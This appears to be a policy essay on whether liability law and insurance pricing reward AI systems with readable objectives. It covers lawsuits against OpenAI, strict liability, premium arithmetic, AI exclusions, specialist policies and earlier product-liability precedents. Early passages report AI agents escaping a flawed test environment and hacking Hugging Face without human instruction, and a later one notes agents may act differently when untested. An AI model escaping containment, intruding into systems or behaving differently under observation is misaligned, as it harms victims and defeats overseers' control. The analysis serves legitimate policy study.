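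California's Section 1714.46 removes one possible advantage of building an unpredictable system. The developer of the hotel's agent couldn't escape liability by arguing that the network chose the heaters on its own. The developer could still dispute causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen the purchase.

The computer-crime statute requires knowledge, which may favour opacity, as a negligence rule does if it judges developers only by what they knew. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were "running amok without proper safeguards", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Federal law raises a similar problem. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, could apply to a company whose AI agent broke into a system without human instruction.

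California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the most prominent suit on 16 November, against OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centers on poor monitoring and containment. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

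The complaint's introduction mentions opacity, but as background to these accusations. Bonta writes that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably" and argues that the company should therefore have contained them better. He also stresses the need to understand how AI models operate and what went wrong, but he blames OpenAI for withholding information from his office, not for building models that are hard to understand. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Publishing such findings gives a company's opponents evidence, even if the research makes its systems safer.

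Bonta's argument could still give developers an indirect reason to make their models inspectable. If unpredictable models require stronger containment, a developer that understands its model better might justify spending less on isolation and monitoring. A court would probably want proof that the readable objective governed the model's actions. But it might require the same containment for any model that can find new flaws in other companies' software, whatever the design.

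OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In court, *The T.J. Hooper* would limit that argument, since an entire industry can be careless. OpenAI also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

The size of any penalty is uncertain. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with court orders, restitution and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and surrendering profits could cost far more. An order to improve monitoring would also make opaque models more expensive to develop, but it would do the same to inspectable models unless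 it exempted them.

Many of the other recent suits against OpenAI have little to do with agents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight that state attorneys general announced on 14 October. These suits share large identical passages and often resemble earlier claims against Meta.

### Whether advanced AI is abnormally dangerous

American law already imposes strict liability on a few activities classed as abnormally dangerous or ultrahazardous, such as blasting with dynamite. If training or running advanced AI were one of them, claimants wouldn't have to prove that the design was defective or that the developer was careless. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that it should be. Guardrails on AI models are bound to be imperfect, so some risk to digital infrastructure remains however careful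 the developer is. Under Porcaro's proposed rule, a claimant could recover the full loss from either the company hosting a model or the company using it. Juries would no longer have to work out from cutting-edge research what reasonable care looks like.

Courts applying the Restatement's current test ask whether the activity creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. Porcaro concedes that the emphasis on physical harm is an obstacle, since the agents at Hugging Face took data. He thinks courts could still stretch the doctrine, particularly where a cyberattack causes physical damage. It is also hard to show that AI use in general is uncommon. Companies use purchasing agents in ordinary business, so the hotel's agent would almost certainly fall outside the doctrine. Testing an experimental model with advanced hacking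 skills is more likely to qualify.

A further objection comes from *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a railway tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable. He considered negligence law adequate because careful maintenance and handling could have prevented the leak. OpenAI could use California's own allegations to make the same argument about the Hugging Face attack. If the attack happened because OpenAI built a poor test environment and ignored warnings, reasonable care might have prevented it. Plaintiffs may plead both strict liability and negligence, but evidence for one tends to weaken the other.

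Opacity is probably the best answer to Posner's objection. If nobody can check what a powerful model is pursuing, it is hard to be confident that reasonable care has made it safe. The same reasoning could exempt an inspectable model from strict liability if its developer could show that care does control the risk. In the earlier example, such an exemption raised the yearly value of an inspectable design to a careful developer from $4 million to $18.4 million. If a court declared all advanced AI abnormally dangerous, that value would stay at $4 million.

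Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The concern about open-source AI makes sense, because developers can't monitor or correct the copies of their models that other people run. But pushing AI companies into their customers' businesses could help inspectability. If the developer of the hotel's agent ran the purchasing service itself, it would bear more of the cost of bad orders and keep more of the savings from preventing them.

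### The push for liability in Washington

The Trump administration wants to rely on liability without first settling these questions. In September 2026 Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed it, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Refusing an exemption preserves whatever incentives existing law provides but adds none. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for harm by AI agents. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. A developer choosing a design now has to discount any legal savings by the chance that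 courts will never impose the liability.

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences for delay. Kahn called this the closest the administration had come to mandating anything from AI labs. Under a disclosure duty, a company has a reason to find its incidents quickly, which depends on logs and monitoring, but no added reason to make a model's objective readable.

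Criminal law seems even less likely to influence design. FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the bureau should go after people who created models with the intention of committing a crime. A developer whose agent broke into another company by accident would not fit that description, whether or not anyone could read the agent's objective.

Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. How this would affect inspectability depends on what prosecutors and claimants would have to prove. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, expects questions of accountability to focus on what companies knew, how well they understood what could happen, and what guardrails they had. Developers would have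 more reason to make a model's objective readable if they were liable for whatever a reasonable inspection before release would have revealed, rather than only for what they knew.

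## How insurers price AI risk, and whether inspectability lowers the premium

Insurers have to price a developer's liability before any court has ruled on it. If they charged less to cover a system whose objective they could read, an inspectable design would save its developer money every year, even without an accident. Whether they charge less depends on how they set premiums and what they check before quoting one.

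### What a premium is made of

An insurance premium has four main parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + cost of capital + ambiguity loading

The expected loss is the probability of a claim multiplied by its likely size. Expenses include sales, administration and handling claims. The insurer also has to hold capital in case claims are worse than expected, and its investors want a return on that money. The insurer adds an ambiguity loading because it is unsure of the probability of a claim.

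Suppose two developers of hotel purchasing agents each want $10 million of liability cover for a year. For the inspectable agent, the insurer's engineers agree that the chance of a full $10 million claim is 1%. For the opaque agent, half the engineers estimate 0.2% and half estimate 1.8%. Both agents average 1%, so the expected loss is the same.

| Part of the premium | Inspectable agent | Opaque agent |
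|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expenses | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of capital, at 8% | $80,000 (on $1 million) | $120,000 (on $1.5 million) |
| Ambiguity loading | $0 | $40,000 |
| Premium | $210,000 | $290,000 |

The insurer adds the $40,000 loading because it gives more weight to the pessimists and prices the opaque agent as if the probability were 1.4%. It also holds more capital so that it can survive if the pessimists are right. *Ambiguity and insurance*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, sets out a theory of this behaviour. In its model, the insurer maximises profit but must keep the risk of ruin acceptably low across a range of estimates. Under general conditions, a more ambiguous set of policies requires at least as much capital as a less ambiguous one.

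Ambiguity therefore costs the developer of the opaque agent $80,000 a year, more than a quarter of its premium. An inspection could remove that cost, but it might also show that the agent is riskier than the insurer had assumed. If the insurer found that the true probability was 0.2%, the premium would fall to $130,000, assuming $1 million of capital. If it found 1.8%, the premium would stay at $290,000. If the charge for ambiguity were smaller, the developer of the more dangerous agent would pay more after an inspection than before, which is what deters inspection in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model.

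### What insurers charge for not knowing

Surveys suggest that insurance professionals charge much higher premiums when risks are ambiguous. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports three surveys covering actuaries (who calculate recommended prices), underwriters and reinsurers (who insure insurers).

The researchers sent questionnaires to 1,165 actuaries and received 463 valid replies. In one scenario, a manufacturer wanted to insure a warranty on 100,000 computers, each costing $100 to repair if a component failed. The cover was $10 million and, at a 1% chance of failure, the expected loss was $100,000, both the same as in the example above. If the components failed independently, the median actuary's price works out at about $105,000 when the probability was known and $200,000 when it was ambiguous. If the components would either all fail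 or all survive, the corresponding prices were about $122,000 and $1.1 million.

Copies of one AI agent resemble the second case because they have the same faults. An insurer covering every hotel that uses the agent would have much more reason to find out what the agent is pursuing than an insurer covering one hotel. The ninefold increase is a rough figure, because only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version of the scenario. Six other actuaries, all of whom had received a questionnaire with ambiguous probabilities, replied that they would not insure the risks at all.

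The underwriters priced cover for risks such as a leak from an underground storage tank. The best estimate was a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, or an expected loss of $10,000. The researchers made the probability ambiguous by telling underwriters that experts disagreed widely about it, and made the size of the loss uncertain by giving a range, such as zero to $2 million.

| What the underwriter knew | Average premium for the tank |
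|---|---|
| Probability and size of loss | $17,500 |
| Size of loss only | $27,000 |
| Probability only | $24,400 |
| Neither | $32,300 |

AI liability is closest to the last row. CSIS lists generative AI losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A readable objective might help an underwriter estimate how often a purchasing agent will cause harm, but not how much a jury will award for a burn. Removing only the ambiguity about probability would lower the tank premium by 24%, from $32,300 to $24,400.

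The reinsurers' replies followed the same pattern, with implied prices between 26% and 69% higher when the probability was ambiguous, depending on the type of risk. Only 9% of those contacted gave valid answers, so the researchers added interviews, which suggest that the kind of ambiguity matters as well as the amount. Reinsurers would probably offer cover at a higher price if experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar, but they tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact or doubted the quality of the information. Kunreuther and colleagues connect these refusals to adverse selection, in which the customers most eager to buy insurance are those who know their risk is high.

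If neither the insurer nor the developer of an opaque agent knows what the agent is pursuing, the insurer faces an unfamiliar risk and can charge more to cover it. If the developer has audit findings that it won't share, the insurer may refuse coverage. An insurer could also refuse to cover an inspectable agent if the developer kept the agent's scoring list secret, because the insurer would know that the list existed. Inspectability therefore helps with insurance only if the developer is willing to let the insurer inspect the agent.

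Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues found a smaller effect in a later paper, *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011). They asked 80 US insurance professionals to price cover against $100,000 of damage to a house by fire, flood or hurricane. In one version, two risk-modelling firms agreed on a 1% probability. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and in a third, one firm said 0.5% and the other 2%. On average, one-year premiums were 25% higher with the range and 30% higher with the disagreement than with the agreed 1% estimate.

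Part of that increase may not be a charge for ambiguity. An insurer who averaged 0.5% and 2% would get 1.25%, a quarter higher than 1%. The researchers tested for this and still found a significant effect, but their accepted manuscript uses an averaged loss of $1,125, whereas the two estimates average $1,250.

All the prices in these surveys were also hypothetical, so nobody lost a customer by asking too much. In a competitive market, an insurer less worried about ambiguity could undercut the others. The surveys are good evidence that insurers dislike ambiguity, but they probably overstate the discount a developer could get by removing it.

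### Claims histories and causal models

Insurers can reduce their uncertainty by waiting for claims or by studying what causes them. Kunreuther and colleagues distinguish experience rating, which relies on a customer's record of losses, from feature rating, which relies on what the customer does, such as how much hazardous material it stores. Insurers face the same choice with AI. A Gallagher Re executive quoted by The Royal Gazette asked whether to estimate the frequency and severity of claims from lawsuits or to "actually plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them".

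Experience rating gives inspectability hardly any direct value. Suppose 1,000 hotels use the opaque agent, and the insurer doesn't know whether each hotel's yearly chance of a claim is 0.2% or 1.8%. After one year it should have seen about two claims if the lower estimate is right and 18 if the higher one is, so it can usually tell which is right without anyone reading the agent's objective. An inspectable design would lower later premiums only by preventing claims, and an opaque design that prevented as many would earn the same discount.

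Waiting for claims to accumulate doesn't work for rare accidents. If each hotel had a one in 100,000 chance per year of a ruinous fire, an insurer covering 1,000 hotels would wait a century on average to see one. Updates to the agent also make old claims less useful, because last year's losses may have come from a version that no longer exists.

The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin notes in Carrier Management (2026) that most AI litigation so far has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities. An insurer that relied on those cases would learn a lot about copyright suits over training data, which an inspectable objective would not prevent, but little about AI agents that buy dangerous heaters.

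A causal model breaks an accident into steps and estimates each one. For the hotel agent, the expected number of injuries might be

orders of electrical goods × share that are uncertified × chance that an uncertified product injures someone

An underwriter can work out much of the second number from the inspectable agent's scoring list. Certification is worth only 10 points, so an uncertified heater wins whenever it leads by more than that on price and delivery combined. If the developer makes certification a hard limit, the share falls to almost zero, leaving only cases where a network misreads a certificate. The underwriter could lower the premium the same day, without waiting a year for claims.

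The underwriter could instead test the opaque agent with 1,000 mock orders. If it bought uncertified goods in 50 of them, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of less than 1.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to set a price if real orders resemble the mock ones and the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The experiments with shopping agents and the reruns of real incidents give reasons to doubt both. A readable objective therefore helps an underwriter most in predicting behaviour in untested conditions.

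A scoring list also costs little to inspect, because an underwriter could read one in an afternoon. In the tank survey, ambiguity about probability added $9,500 to the premium, while testing a tank cost about $1,000 at the time, so a test that resolved the ambiguity would have been well worth its price. By comparison, the least thorough audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale costs at least $300,000, although it covers a whole frontier AI company, and no insurer would pay that to remove an $80,000 charge for ambiguity.

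For now, neither kind of evidence leads reliably to a price. In *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve writes that underwriters would need some measurable property of an AI system that predicts how often losses occur, then how large they are, and then how they add up across many customers. He has seen no public demonstration of this. According to Global Reinsurance, Gallagher Re similarly complains that benchmarks measure how well a model performs, not how it fails.

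In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist are more hopeful that standards and audits will make AI risk measurable. They have a commercial interest, since Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and Trout consults for it. But even they describe good risk models for frontier AI as the missing component, and argue that insurers can't reward safe behaviour effectively without them.

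### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

Many companies already have some cover for AI without having paid for it. Their general policies don't mention AI, so an AI accident counts like any other. Insurers call this silent cover. AIUC estimated in a July 2026 report, cited by CSIS, that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was through silent cover. Premiums for silent cover don't depend on the customer's AI, so an inspectable agent can't lower them.

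Insurers are now preparing to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. The second removes cover only for advertising claims, such as defamation. The third applies to policies for products and completed work.

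The definition of generative AI has no exception for inspectable designs. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the advertising version, defines it as any machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". A purchasing agent that consisted only of a handwritten scoring list would fall outside this definition. But the hotel's inspectable agent also uses networks to shortlist offers and read photographs, and an insurer could argue that their outputs are responses. If that is right and one of those networks contributed to the purchase, the exclusion could apply to the burned guest's claim, however readable the rest of the agent was.

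Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions in insurers' filings by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force, compared with none in mid-2025. These records show where insurers may use an exclusion, not how many policies contain one. Insurance Business' *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and W.R. Berkley had all filed exclusions by April. CSIS notes that AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

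Insurers and their advisers give several reasons for excluding AI:

- Losses may arrive together. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that approves an entire defective production run and causes thousands of identical claims.
- There is little loss history from which to calculate a price, a problem that Lyons also describes.
- Insurers don't know how their customers use AI. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, cited by CSIS, 144 market participants mostly gave opinions instead of data, because insurers collect so little information about AI when they sell a policy.
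- Outsiders can't test some of the most capable models. In Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, Gallagher Re uses Anthropic's Mythos, which was available only to selected partners, as its main example.

The last two reasons concern a kind of opacity that an inspectable design does not fix. Customers could describe their AI systems to insurers, and Anthropic could let an insurer's experts test Mythos, even if no one made the systems' objectives readable.

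The exclusions may be narrower than the filings suggest. McMullin expects some insurers to cover AI for an extra premium and others to hesitate to exclude it, because a policy that excludes AI is hard to sell to companies that use it everywhere. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions and called for a more nuanced approach. But CSIS reports that ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents. Much would depend on how ISO defines an agent. A form that exempted systems with enforced, readable spending and safety limits from the exclusion would directly reward part of an inspectable design.

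An exclusion favours inspectability in one way, because a developer without insurance pays for accidents itself and so keeps all the savings from preventing them. This incentive works only while the developer can afford the damages, and a small company that loses its cover may be unable to pay them after one serious accident.

### What the specialist policies test

A few companies sell insurance policies written for AI. Some are based at Lloyd's, a London insurance market, and sell cover on behalf of the insurers that provide the money.

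| Product | What the insurer examines | What triggers payment | Limit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | The performance of a particular AI system | Accuracy or error rate misses an agreed target | At most $25–50 million, CSIS's range for specialist policies |
| Armilla | Evaluations of the AI system | The system errs or fails to perform as intended, and someone suffers a loss | $25 million or more |
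| AIUC | Certification under its AIUC-1 standard, including thousands of simulated attacks | A liability claim over the insured AI system | Up to $50 million |
| Testudo | The provider of the underlying model, the use of AI and the customer's business | A liability claim over generative AI | $9.25 million |

An inspectable objective could affect the price of some of these products more than others, but none is known to offer a discount for one.

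Since 2018, Munich Re has sold aiSure, which pays out when an AI system falls below a performance target. The insurer and customer agree on the target in advance, so a system that performs worse doesn't necessarily cost more to insure. Suppose an inspectable agent makes the right purchase 94% of the time every month, while an opaque agent averages 97% but sometimes drops to 90%. If each target is two points below the system's average, only the opaque agent will trigger a payment, so it should have the higher premium. This kind of policy rewards predictable performance, and inspectability would help if it made an agent more predictable. But Munich Re could tell which agent is more predictable from their monthly results, without reading either agent's objective.

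The wording of Armilla's policy could make a written objective a disadvantage. Armilla says the policy covers an AI system's failure to perform as intended, as well as critical errors and inaccuracies that lead to damages. The inspectable hotel agent gave certification ten points, as its list specified, and then bought the heaters. An insurer could argue that the agent performed as intended and that the error was the developer's. The developer of the opaque agent has no list that its insurer could use this way. Clearer policy wording would solve the problem, for instance by covering mistakes in the written objective.

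Armilla's policy also has to fit alongside cyber insurance. Chaucer, an insurer that works with Armilla, describes an arrangement where Armilla's policy covers losses from a model's behaviour if no cyber event has occurred, and a separate cyber policy covers breaches. If an agent broke into another company's systems, the insurers would first have to decide which policy applies. That would depend on what the agent did, so logs of its actions would matter more than its objective.

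AIUC comes closest to pricing from causes, because it tests the system before insuring it. An agent with a hard limit on uncertified goods should do well in simulations that try to make it buy them, but so should an opaque agent with a filter in front of the payment system. Proeve is also concerned that AIUC's and Armilla's evaluations aren't independent, since each company also sells the insurance. He points out that scores vary with the test set, the evaluator and the version of the model. A readable list would not vary with the evaluator, so it could serve as a fixed reference, though only for the part of the system it controls.

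Testudo asks for much less. Its co-founder George Lewin-Smith told S&P Global that it can provide a quote within an hour from "high-level factors" such as the provider of the underlying model. Before the launch, Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reported that Testudo's policy would not involve invasive, time-consuming audits and would be for companies that use AI, not those that develop or customise it. The hotel chain could therefore buy this policy, but the developer of its agent could not. Atrium, one of the insurers behind Testudo, gives the policy's limit as $9.25 million.

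Testudo's method could still eventually reward a safer developer. If the premium depends on whose model the customer uses, customers pay less for insurance when their developer's models attract fewer lawsuits, so that developer can charge them more for its models. But the reward depends on having a good litigation record, and an opaque model can have one too.

Most technology companies buy standard professional liability cover with an AI clause added. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, insurers such as Hiscox and Hartford sell this cover and set the premium by revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, as they would for payroll software. A developer that replaced an opaque agent with an inspectable one would pay the same premium, or a lower one if its sales fell.

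Insurers can have reasons not to inspect. Proeve, who once worked at a cyber insurance company, learned there that an insurer can itself be liable if it finds a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing about it. Customers also fear that the insurer will use internal information against them in a dispute over a claim. Both problems would apply to a scoring list. An underwriter who read that fire safety counted for 10 points out of 100 would have to raise it with the developer, and the developer might worry that the insurer would use the list to refuse to pay after a fire.

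An inspectable objective is most likely to affect the price when an underwriter is already examining a particular system in detail. CSIS observes that specialist policies are easier to underwrite if the customer controls both the model and its deployment. In 2024, the insurer AXA XL introduced an early AI clause that covered companies that developed or deployed their own generative models, but not those that used services such as ChatGPT. A developer negotiating that kind of policy could show the underwriter its model's objective and ask for better terms. The market for these policies is small, and Proeve calls the total premium "immaterial".

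### Driverless cars and the test of results

Insurers are further along with driverless cars, because they have large numbers of motor claims to compare them with. The reinsurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo have published two joint studies of liability claims. One, by Di Lillo and colleagues (2023), covered 3.8 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel. The cars caused 0.78 property damage claims and no injury claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 and 1.11 for human drivers.

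The second study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024), extended this to 25.3 million miles. Its human-driver baseline came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles.

| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

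Waymo employees were among the authors, and the robotaxis drove in a few cities that the company had chosen. With only two injury claims, some of the difference could also be luck. But if Waymo's cars averaged seven such claims over this distance, they would have only about a 3% chance of two or fewer. An underwriter could therefore be fairly confident that the cars caused fewer injury claims than human drivers, without knowing anything about the cars' objective.

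Insurers have also based discounts for automated driving on results. In January 2026, Lemonade announced a policy for Teslas that would cut the price per mile by about half while Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was engaged. A human still has to supervise the software, so the discount applies to the driver and the system together. Tesla has described the software as a neural network trained end to end, which is an opaque design. Lemonade needs data from the car showing when the software was driving, so the discount depends on good records but does not require the software to have a readable objective.

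Insurers now price common motor accidents largely on results rather than inspection. The same could happen with purchasing agents. An agent makes far more decisions than a car makes journeys, so if insurers collected data on bad orders, refunds and minor injuries, they could learn within months which agents were expensive to insure. An inspectable design would have a price advantage only during those months, and after major updates if insurers stopped trusting the old data.

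A safety record is much less informative about the worst accidents. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.3 deaths over the distance in the second Waymo study. An insurer would learn almost nothing if Waymo's cars caused none. A robotaxi company can eventually drive enough miles to show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers, but an AI developer can't accumulate a comparable record of disasters that affect thousands of customers at once.

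Insurers would value a readable objective most for catastrophic accidents of this kind, because claims data will not resolve the ambiguity and the actuaries in the survey charged most for ambiguity when losses were correlated. But insurers also most want to exclude or cap cover for these accidents. Inspectability could therefore lower the premium for catastrophic risk only if insurers were willing, or required, to cover it.

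## What liability and insurance did to the design of earlier technologies

Makers of boilers, aircraft and medical implants were paying for accidents long before companies sold AI agents, and those payments sometimes led them to change their designs. A safer design isn't always easier to examine, though. A shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones prevents injuries but records nothing for an investigator. Investigators can learn a great deal from a flight recorder, but it can't prevent the crash it records. An inspectable AI design is supposed to help with both prevention and investigation, so the closest precedents are products that engineers changed in order to see inside them.

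### Liability costs and research budgets

In 1993 the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published a pioneering statistical study of liability and innovation. It examined how large American firms' spending on liability insurance in the 1980s related to their research intensity, which is research spending relative to sales. According to Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), the study found that liability costs raised research intensity by 15% at the sample average but reduced it at very high levels of liability. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were responding to claims about defective designs.

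The study compared different firms instead of following a change in the law, so causation could run the other way. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi 2012) reports that industries with rapid technological change had high liability costs relative to sales, and acknowledges that causality is hard to establish. Viscusi is more pessimistic about the results than Galasso and Luo, and stresses that very high liability costs lead firms to withdraw products and cancel new ones. Even if moderate liability encourages research, a developer could spend its research money on better filters instead of a readable objective.

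An earlier study by Galasso and Luo looked at the liability of customers. It found that when American states limited doctors' liability for malpractice, inventors patented fewer medical devices. Galasso and Luo favour the explanation that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that make injuries less likely. By the same reasoning, hotels that had to pay for their AI agents' mistakes might look for agents they could check, and developers would have a reason to supply them.

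### Suppliers who stopped selling

In the 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont sold polymers to makers of medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with the devices. Many patients sued DuPont, which had only supplied a material but could afford to pay. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits. Suppliers then began to withdraw from the entire implant market.

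Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It fell more among American firms than among foreign ones, which had better access to foreign polymers, so lost supplies probably explain more of the decline than lost demand. The suppliers' polymer patenting did not fall noticeably, because implants were a small part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract the value of any injuries avoided.

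They suggest the same could happen in AI, where many small companies build on inputs from a few large ones. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year in profit from supplying a general-purpose model to developers of purchasing agents, and expects $15 million a year in claims. It could give up the $10 million by no longer supplying them. Rebuilding the model around a readable objective might prevent many of the claims, but would make the model perform worse for all the company's customers. If those customers spend $5 billion a year, losing 1% of those sales would cost $50 million. Liability would then remove purchasing agents from the market without making the model any more inspectable.

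Lawsuits against device makers themselves had a milder effect. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that companies that were sued, and others selling the same kind of device, introduced fewer new products but did not slow their patenting. If the same held for inspectable agents, developers would keep inventing them but be slower to sell them.

### Small aircraft and the 18-year limit

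American makers of small aircraft spent $24 million paying and fighting liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in a review of the evidence on product liability and safety, note that the fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s, before strict liability applied to aircraft makers. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that liability made flying more dangerous because it raised prices and cut sales of new aircraft by 90%, so owners kept flying old ones. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000.

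Liability was one of several causes of the slump. GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, also cites recessions, the high cost of owning an aircraft and declining interest in flying. Manufacturers shipped 18,000 aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. That year, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most product liability suits against the manufacturer once a small aircraft was 18 years old. Shipments tripled by 2000, although a strong economy helped and prices kept rising.

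The age limit let researchers separate the behaviour of owners from that of manufacturers. A manufacturer can't redesign an aircraft it sold 18 years ago, so if accidents fall when its liability ends, the people who fly and maintain the aircraft must have become more careful. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. Allowing for age, model and year, the yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11% when manufacturers were no longer liable. The published version puts the fall at 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). When they reran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, the drop disappeared. Owners who could no longer sue also flew far less at night, and their pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Hotels might similarly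 check fewer orders if the agent's developer always paid for the bad ones.

The limit on old claims is weak evidence of how liability affects new designs. The clearest design change Polinsky and Shavell describe in small aircraft came from the market. Cirrus fitted its planes with a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft if the pilot loses control, and became the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft in significant part because of it. Buyers could easily understand what the parachute was for, but an AI agent's readable objective is harder to sell that way unless hotels have already had trouble with agents they couldn't check.

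### Cars, vaccines and written trade-offs

Polinsky and Shavell found much the same in two other industries. Makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus faced an average of two lawsuits a year in 1978–80 and 217 a year in 1985–87, yet the vaccine barely changed. For cars, John Graham found that liability had no detectable effect on deaths. He also studied five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank and the adoption of airbags, and concluded that manufacturers had responded mainly to regulators and to concern for their reputations. He found that liability had sometimes hastened improvements in these cases, partly through bad publicity, but had never been necessary for them.

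Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the evidence is limited, but conclude that liability probably adds little to the safety of widely sold products that buyers and regulators already watch closely. Purchasing agents have no regulator comparable to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so liability could affect them more. It could still fail to encourage a useful precaution, because courts, like buyers and regulators, may overlook one when nobody has good information about how much harm it prevents. A developer that wants credit in court for a readable objective would need evidence of how much harm that readability prevents.

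Car makers also learned that writing down a safety decision can be expensive. Viscusi describes a case in which jurors awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after it analysed whether to change a door latch on its minivans. The change would have cost $100,000 in retooling and 50 cents per vehicle. An appeals court later threw out the award, but in an experiment by Viscusi, mock jurors also punished a company for weighing costs against lives, even though they knew it had used the government's own method and had valued each life at more than courts usually award.

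The hotel agent's scoring list is a written trade-off of the same kind. The developer of an opaque agent makes similar trade-offs when choosing what to reward in training, but they may be spread over thousands of examples, which are harder for a lawyer to show a jury. Making certification a hard limit reduces the legal risk of the inspectable agent, because its list then no longer trades safety against price.

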